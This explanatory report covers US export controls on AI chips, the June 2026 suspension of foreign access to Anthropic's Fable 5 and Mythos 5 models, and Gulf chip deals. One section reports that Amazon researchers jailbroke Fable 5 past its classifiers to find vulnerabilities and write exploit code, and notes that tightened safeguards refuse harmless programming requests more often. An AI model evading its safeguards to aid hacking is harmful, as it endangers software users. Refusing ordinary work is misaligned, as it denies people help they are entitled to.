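# How middle powers respond to restricted access to advanced AI

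## How the United States came to grade countries' access to AI chips

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised chips and leading models that few companies can produce. American companies design most of the chips and have trained most of the strongest models. Since January 2025 the United States government has graded other countries' access to the chips, and in June 2026 it briefly cut all foreigners off from two leading American models. These restrictions matter most to middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic influence that host no leading AI developer. Some have bargained with the United States for better terms. Others have spent public money on their own computing centres and models, or bought from Chinese suppliers as well as American ones. Several have joined the rival groupings on AI that the United States and China have set up.

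The term "middle power" is disputed. Some scholars of international relations use it for states of the second rank in economic and military strength, and others for states that mediate and build coalitions, whatever their size. Canada and Australia appear on nearly every list, but India, a nuclear power with the world's largest population, and Israel, with about ten million people, fit less easily. This report counts any country that depends on AI from elsewhere as a middle power, which includes Germany, Japan, Brazil and Malaysia and excludes only the United States and China. Britain's inclusion is arguable because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though it is American-owned.

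### Chips and the reach of American law

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned, until its outputs improve. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few of these operations at a time, while a graphics processing unit, a type of chip first developed to draw images on screens, handles thousands. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre to train a single model, and they also need chips to run the model once it is trained. The industry calls this processing power "compute". It is often measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute supplied by a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

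Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and a buyer in Riyadh or São Paulo may never deal with anyone in the United States. American law can still cover the sale through the foreign direct product rule, part of the Export Administration Regulations, which are administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule sets two conditions. The chip must be the direct product of American technology or software, or come from a factory that is itself such a product or whose major equipment is. It must also be going to a destination that the rule covers. Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition, because advanced chip factories outside China rely on American equipment and chip designers rely on American software. This reliance creates a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that so few firms or states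 control that they can deny it to others. When a sale meets both conditions, the government can require an export licence, which is its permission to send a controlled item abroad or to give a foreign person access to it.

The United States first used this power over AI chips against China, in October 2022. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised and widened those controls. From November 2023 exporters needed a licence to ship chips to many more countries. The regulations sort countries into lettered groups, and the requirement applied to D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to D:1 and D:4, which cover countries that raise other security concerns. Countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, the groups of favoured partners, were exempt. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia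 were in D:4 and needed licences. India was in A:5 and Israel in A:6, so neither did. Brazil and Malaysia were in none of the three restricted groups.

The bureau handled the new licence applications one at a time. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), some approvals for the UAE came only after months of negotiation, in which the Emirati company G42 agreed to drop its Chinese investments and remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Officials considered the outcome a success but thought the method unworkable on a larger scale, so they wanted a standard procedure that would cover every country at once.

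### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published that procedure in January 2025, in its last week in office, as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Its main purpose was to stop China from getting chips, or the use of chips, through third countries. American officials feared that Chinese institutions were renting compute from foreign data centres or setting up shell companies in countries that could still import freely. The Carnegie Endowment gives equal weight to a second aim, which was to keep the ability to build the most capable systems physically inside the United States and its closest allies while still letting American companies sell abroad.

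The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement to different degrees for three classes of country, which commentators called tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers there could import chips without limit once they signed a certificate promising not to pass them on to restricted parties. The exemption depended on ownership as well as location, so a data centre in France with a Brazilian parent company did not qualify.

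Tier 3 was country group D:5 plus Macau. The bureau would presume that it should refuse export licenses for these countries and for their companies' subsidiaries anywhere, which was close to existing policy.

All other countries were in Tier 2, the middle tier. They included India, Israel, Brazil, Malaysia, the Gulf monarchies and 19 NATO members, among them Poland and Portugal. The bureau would presume approval of licences for a Tier 2 country until that country reached a national cap, and would then refuse them. The cap was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027 combined.

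TPP is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16). The cap of 790 million TPP therefore equals about 49,900 H100s, and is usually described as 50,000 H100-equivalents. Washington could raise the cap by up to 100 per cent for a government that gave it security assurances.

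Buyers could obtain chips outside the national cap in two ways. The first was through small orders. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the cap because the bureau counted only licensed chips. The limit applied to the ultimate owner, so a company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

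The second and much larger route was for validated end users, companies that the bureau approved in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Their chips also did not count against the national cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms. A company headquartered in a Tier 2 country could apply for validation one country at a time, and its allowance grew each quarter until 2027.

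| Limit under the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP (millions) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Tier 2 national cap, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| The same cap, with government assurances | up to 1,580 | up to 100,000 |
| Validated Tier 2 company, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same company, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
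| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

To be validated, a company needed data centres that met the security standard the American government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. It also had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain, have no ties to the militaries or military-intelligence services of restricted countries, report its chips twice a year and disclose its customers. The company's government needed an arrangement with Washington as well. Either government could end that arrangement, and the company could then lose its validation.

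Companies from the United States and Tier 1 could obtain a universal validation, which covered most of the world. It let them place at most 25 per cent of their total compute outside the United States and Tier 1, and at most 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Because the limits were percentages, they favoured the largest firms. A cloud company that owned a million H100-equivalents could install 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than the national cap for everyone in Malaysia without validation. The easiest way for a Tier 2 government to get a large data centre was therefore to let an American company own it. The Carnegie Endowment describes this design as a deliberate choice to use American cloud providers as gatekeepers.

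The fixed national cap would also have covered a smaller share of the computing needed for the largest training runs each year, because those runs were growing. Faster chips would not have helped, since the cap limited total performance. Nvidia's later B200 rates at about 36,000 TPP, so the cap amounted to some 22,000 of those. If a country had devoted its entire allowance to one model, 50,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, a plausible figure for a large cluster, would have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. In early 2025 that was enough for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. If the largest runs then grow fourfold a year, roughly the pace of the preceding decade, the same chips would need about a year to match a leading run of early 2026 and four years to match one of early 2027.

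Better training methods make the cap less restrictive, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. But they also help the leaders, so a capped country could keep improving its models and still fall further behind. Under the rule's schedule, a validated company's allowance was to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the national cap stayed the same. The cap was a quarter larger than one such company's allowance at the start and would have been less than a sixth of it by 2027.

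The rule's last major element was a new control on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The bureau controlled them because whoever holds a model's weights can run, copy or retrain it. The control started at 10²⁶ training operations. It did not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the threshold was to rise as those models improved. A closed model was exempt if it had been trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one. By default, the bureau would refuse licenses for companies from outside the United States and Tier 1. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no model met the threshold in January 2025. Customers abroad could still send questions to a model on a company's servers, and Washington did not restrict that kind of access until June 2026.

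### Objections to the rule

Nvidia and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that if most of the world had to accept quotas and inspections to buy American chips, it would buy Chinese chips instead, and the United States would lose the market and the influence that came with it.

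The administration replied that it had no evidence that China could export AI chips in large numbers. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips, and China was still stockpiling and smuggling Western chips to meet demand at home. The Carnegie Endowment largely agreed, but warned that American leverage might erode once Chinese factories could produce at scale. On the evidence available in January 2025, the officials had the stronger argument, but it held only as long as China's chip shortage lasted. By setting a cap that ran to the end of 2027, they were assuming that the shortage would last three years.

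The diplomatic objection was harder to answer. The rule put India, which Washington was courting as a partner against China, and more than half the members of NATO in the same legal class as states with no security relationship with the United States. A government in that position could reasonably conclude that the rule protected the dominance of American companies as much as American security. The cap would have directly affected only the few countries planning data centres on that scale, but these included several of the most ambitious middle powers.

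The rule had supporters too. The House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to go ahead with it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, endorsed its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*.

### From a general rule to separate deals

Companies had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Legally, this was a decision not to enforce, and the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, although many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule.

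In November 2023, the United States began requiring exporters to get a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer itself was in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its own worldwide provision. Because that provision was not being enforced, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, said that it did.

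Washington dealt with governments and companies separately instead of through a general framework. In May 2025, the month it abandoned the rule, it signed an agreement on AI with the UAE. It also began to promote sales through the American AI Exports Program, which encourages companies to offer foreign buyers chips, models and applications as a package. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Promoting the Stack* suggests that the programme can be read as an alternative to the Biden framework that focuses entirely on promoting exports. Washington also loosened its policy towards China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved applications to sell certain chips there from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

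In early 2026 the administration came close to issuing a general replacement for the Biden rule. A final rule reached the White House budget office for review on 26 February, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News. Its new title was "AI Action Plan Implementation", and the bureau's published plan was to rescind parts of the Biden rule and replace them with a "more streamlined framework". A draft from March would have made approval of large chip orders depend on investment in the United States, but the administration withdrew it.

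The bilateral deals still traded chips for investment. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that the Emirati government and certain companies could now receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence, and that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, named G42 and its subsidiary Core42 among the beneficiaries, along with American companies operating in the country such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. The UAE also moved from group D:4 to the favoured group A:5. For most A:5 members that status covers AI chips, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that the UAE's chip access extends only to entities Washington approves.

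### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the bureau released an interim final rule, a form that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule came into force three days later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, an unusual arrangement for a Commerce Department regulation. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order now requires in place of "artificial intelligence".)

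The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and adds that the rule "has never been enforced". This removes the national caps and worldwide licence requirement for chips, as well as the control on model weights. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the bureau kept a licence exemption for exports to private companies that develop, make or warehouse advanced chips, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for such chips. Because Washington kept this jurisdiction, it can add a country to the controlled list without first extending its legal reach.

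The new rule mainly targets rented compute. The bureau had held since January 2009, in an advisory opinion it reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore lawfully use thousands of them in a data centre in a third country. The AI Diffusion Rule had tried to limit this indirectly, by controlling how many chips reached such countries and who ran them, whereas the 2026 rule is based on who the data centre's customers are.

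An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, a D:5 country or Macau. Significant means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, which is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule let any small buyer import each year without a licence. The threshold applies to the combined compute of sites that are networked to run as a unified whole. An operator that signs up a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived also needs a licence, because the change of use requires one. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

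The bureau reviews these applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, which allows Chinese internet companies to do some of their ordinary business abroad. The rule's effect will depend largely on how strictly officials interpret "knowledge" and how well operators can trace their customers' ultimate owners. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, and calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements contestable.

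A separate provision requires a licence to export advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Brazil without a licence, while a Brazilian company has to apply for one. The AI Diffusion Rule also favoured American owners, through its percentage allowances, but it gave locally owned companies a published quantity to plan with.

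Under the text, Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The 2025 tiers ranked countries mainly by alliance and put most of them in one large class. The present system ranks them by how likely Washington thinks chips are to leak to China and by what each country has agreed to in return for access, and a country's position can change within weeks.

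The rule also restored the older licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which covers Saudi Arabia. That requirement exempted members of A:5 and A:6. If the restored version does too, India and Israel are again treated as they were before 2025. The table shows the rules for ordinary buyers in each country. Chinese-owned buyers have needed a licence everywhere since November 2023, and the new data-centre test also applies everywhere.

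| Country | Before January 2025 | Under the tiers (never enforced) | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Licence needed from November 2023 | Tier 2, national cap | No licence for the government and approved companies; others need one |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence needed from November 2023 | Tier 2, national cap | Licence needed |
| India | No licence | Tier 2, national cap | No licence, on the reading above |
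| Israel | No licence | Tier 2, national cap | No licence, on the reading above |
| Brazil | No licence | Tier 2, national cap | Licence needed from 19 November 2026, except for American-owned buyers |
| Malaysia | No licence | Tier 2, national cap | Licence needed from 19 November 2026, except for American-owned buyers |

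## The 2026 suspension of foreign access to American AI models

The chip rules did not stop people abroad from using "hosted" American AI models, which run on their developers' servers, because such use moves neither chips nor model weights across a border. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to limit access to a hosted model that it thought too dangerous for general release. In June the US government began making such decisions itself, first for Anthropic's models and then for OpenAI's.

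### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers in, and at writing code to exploit them. People who maintain software can use the same skill to find the flaws before attackers do. Anthropic therefore gave the model to only about 50 organisations on 7 April, under a restricted programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* presents the programme as a head start for defenders. The first members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia.

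On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing after several weeks of work with the US government and others. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. The first members had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws.

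Anthropic did not publish a list of countries. The *Financial Times* reported the names, citing one person familiar with the matter, and the outlets that repeated its report give slightly different lists. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* lists fourteen countries: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Capital Brief adds the United Kingdom, while Financial News (2026) does not. Even with the United Kingdom there are only fifteen names, so at least one country is missing. NATO, ENISA (the European Union's cybersecurity agency) and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom reportedly joined too.

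Of the fourteen countries, all except India and Switzerland had been in Tier 1 of the AI Diffusion Rule. Anthropic was choosing organisations rather than ranking countries, but its choices covered nearly the same group of allies.

No version of the list names the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Brazil or Malaysia. Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said in a May interview for Nextgov's *Iran’s hackers are coordinating more closely, Israel’s top cyberdefense official says* (2026) that he was pressing the leading developers for access to models such as Mythos to defend government networks. The interview predates the expansion, so it does not show whether Israel gained access later. For the other four countries, the only evidence that they lacked access is their absence from an incomplete list.

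Countries outside the programme still gained something from it. ComplexDiscovery reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, and everyone who installs that version gets the fixes. But nobody in the programme had much reason to examine software that a Brazilian ministry had commissioned for its own network.

### The sequence of events in June

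On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its users' requests and blocked those that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing members.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, apparently including the older Mythos Preview.

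Company staff then met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal reasoning.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, in a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100, all American. Foreign organisations still had no access, and Fable 5 remained unavailable to all users. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

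OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to about 20 companies, because two White House offices had asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request before a release. All the companies were based in the United States, though their employees abroad could use the model, according to an Agence France-Presse report in eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including "global partners".

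On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, eighteen days after imposing them.

| Date (2026) | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A few Glasswing members | General public | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26 June | More than 100 US institutions | Nobody | About 20 US-based companies |
| 1 July | No licence needed; US organisations first | General public | About 20 US-based companies |
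| 8 July | As above | General public | Government clears a broad launch |

### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent such letters fairly often to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found nothing new in the use of this kind of letter but called the order's breadth unprecedented.

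The letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

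The most contested step was to treat remote use as an export. An export normally involves sending an item abroad or releasing technical knowledge to a foreigner. Someone in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the server. The Bureau of Industry and Security's old advisory opinions on rented computing power suggested that using software this way was not an export, and they were still on its website in June 2026. Mayer Brown cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, as a sign that the bureau lacked that power. A pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means. The opinions are stronger evidence because the bureau issued them and companies had relied on them for years.

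Controlling a model itself was also new, since the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify that item. The worldwide scope was even harder to reconcile with the second power, which concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for all foreigners worldwide.

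An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's authority. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the bureau's new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that he had lacked the authority to impose them.

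### The security case and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, a complete failure of the safeguards would have given anyone with an account Mythos 5's abilities.

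Anthropic itself had supplied much of the argument for caution. It described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A week before releasing Fable 5, it wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to make Mythos-level capabilities generally available, and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when officials raised the Amazon findings.

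Anthropic replied that this jailbreak exposed nothing special. It tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak would have given Chinese intelligence officers nothing they could not already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that probably no developer can protect a model against every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

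Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. Still, it named the models, so others could repeat the work, and the government published no evidence in reply. Anthropic also reports that testers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. The improved safeguards block the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but they also refuse harmless programming requests more often.

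The order is easier to defend as a precaution. Anthropic thinks someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and officials who had just learned of a narrower jailbreak could not immediately know how much it unlocked. That uncertainty would justify a short pause in access to Fable 5. It is a weaker explanation for the order on Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. However, Semafor reports that officials thought some of Anthropic's partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too close to China.

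Some observers suspected that the government's order to Anthropic came from a grudge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A grudge is at best an incomplete explanation, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also limited two weeks after the order, though the government requested those limits rather than ordering them.

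### The arrangements since July

No published rule now determines which foreigners may use a new American model, or when. The closest thing to one is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before release, and the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret.

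*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but OpenAI's conduct supports this reading. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the government's request but complied, waiting until 8 July for permission to launch GPT-5.6 widely. Anthropic has since promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. However, the delay to GPT-5.6 lasted only twelve days.

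Foreign organisations were the last to get access in both cases. On 30 June, when the legal controls had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to its international partners. The government's consent evidently still mattered, although the law no longer required it. A foreign government has no tier, quota or timetable from which to judge whether it will have next year's models.

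### How losing a model differs from being refused chips

When Washington refuses a chip licence, it stops future shipments, but the chips already in a country's data centres keep working for years. That gives the country's government time to negotiate or find another supplier. Access to a hosted model can end within hours. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown about seven hours after Lutnick's letter arrived.

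The chip rules had also spared close allies, but the June letter's restrictions applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence service. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from America's best models. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

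A customer who loses access to a hosted model keeps its past outputs, such as repaired software, but has no copy of the model to run. A state with 100,000 H100s in its own data centres could not have run Fable 5 on them, because Anthropic held the weights. Acquiring chips therefore protects a government against this loss only if it also holds the weights of a model to run on them. Open-weight models meet that condition, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a user has downloaded.

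The harm from a cut-off depends on what alternatives are available. In June most customers could switch the same evening to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, with some loss of quality and some work to adapt their software. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium", and expects Washington to restrict access more aggressively if progress speeds up and models gain greater military uses. Providers can restore access to a hosted model as quickly as they cut it off, and Fable 5's users had it again the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls. Recovering from a chip restriction takes longer, because a country must still order the chips, wait for delivery and build facilities to house them.

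## The Gulf: investment and security terms in exchange for chips

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have the energy and money that large data centres need, but they depend on the United States for advanced chips. Chatham House, a British research institute, considers cheap fossil-fuel power the Gulf states' main advantage in AI and thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other input. Since November 2023, all three states have had to negotiate for American export licences. In return, they have offered to invest in the United States, distance themselves from China and, in the UAE's case, help in a war.

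### G42's break with its Chinese partners

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. G42 used to hold shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and it ran partly on Huawei equipment. American officials worried that chips sold to G42 would end up serving Chinese customers.

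In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to the separation from China described earlier and to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The deal made commercial sense for G42 because it could replace its Chinese servers and shares but had no other source of chips as good as Nvidia's in the quantities it wanted.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that the AI Diffusion Rule turned the Microsoft–G42 deal into a general framework, and that others would see the rule as a way for Washington to extract geopolitical concessions (Pasquali, 2025, *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities*). The Trump administration abandoned the rule but kept asking for security commitments, and it began asking for money as well.

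### The May 2025 agreement and the Abu Dhabi campus

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a data centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Companies measure data centres by electrical power because it limits how many chips a site can run, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States and names G42 as leader of a consortium with American partners. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025).

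In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home, and to align its technology-protection rules with American ones. Each gigawatt built in Abu Dhabi therefore commits Emirati investors to finance another in the United States, although they can earn a return on both.

The governments did not announce how many chips the agreement covered. The Decoder's *Saudi Arabia founds AI company Humain* cites a *New York Times* report of talks about hundreds of thousands of Nvidia and AMD chips, some for a partnership with OpenAI and some for G42 directly. Reuters reported a draft figure of 500,000 chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies in the UAE.

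The first licences took months. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that they covered American companies but not G42, and that Washington had issued them only once the UAE had firm plans for its matching investment. Microsoft disclosed in November that it had a licence to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE, or about 19,000 H100-equivalents. G42 received approval on 19 November 2025. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

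A GB300 performs about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so 35,000 GB300s equal roughly 88,000 H100s. That is well above the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all unvalidated buyers in the UAE together over three years. But if G42 had passed the security checks to become a validated end user under that rule, it could have had 100,000 in the UAE by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. Six months of negotiation at the highest level had therefore produced less computing power than G42 could have obtained through the Biden administration's standard procedure.

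Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December 2026 that the first two buildings, with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts (MW), were complete. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the planned campus. A comparable Saudi project allows about 3 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 200 MW would power some 65,000 chips, though many of them may not have arrived yet.

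### Who controls the capacity

American companies will run most of the campus. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the agreement, he said American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. G42 is the builder of Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are the operators. Microsoft runs its own chips elsewhere in the country and uses them to offer customers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

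Reuters reported draft terms that gave G42 a fifth of the chips. This is the only figure for the Emirati share, and neither government has confirmed that the final agreement kept it. Emirati ministries and companies can rent the remaining four-fifths like any other customer, but an American operator decides what to install on them and must obey American orders to withdraw a service.

The July 2026 rule that raised the UAE's export status has no such ratio. As the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out, the licence requirement for advanced chips still applies to the UAE, and the rule lists who is exempt:

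- agencies of the Emirati government, including the armed forces;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

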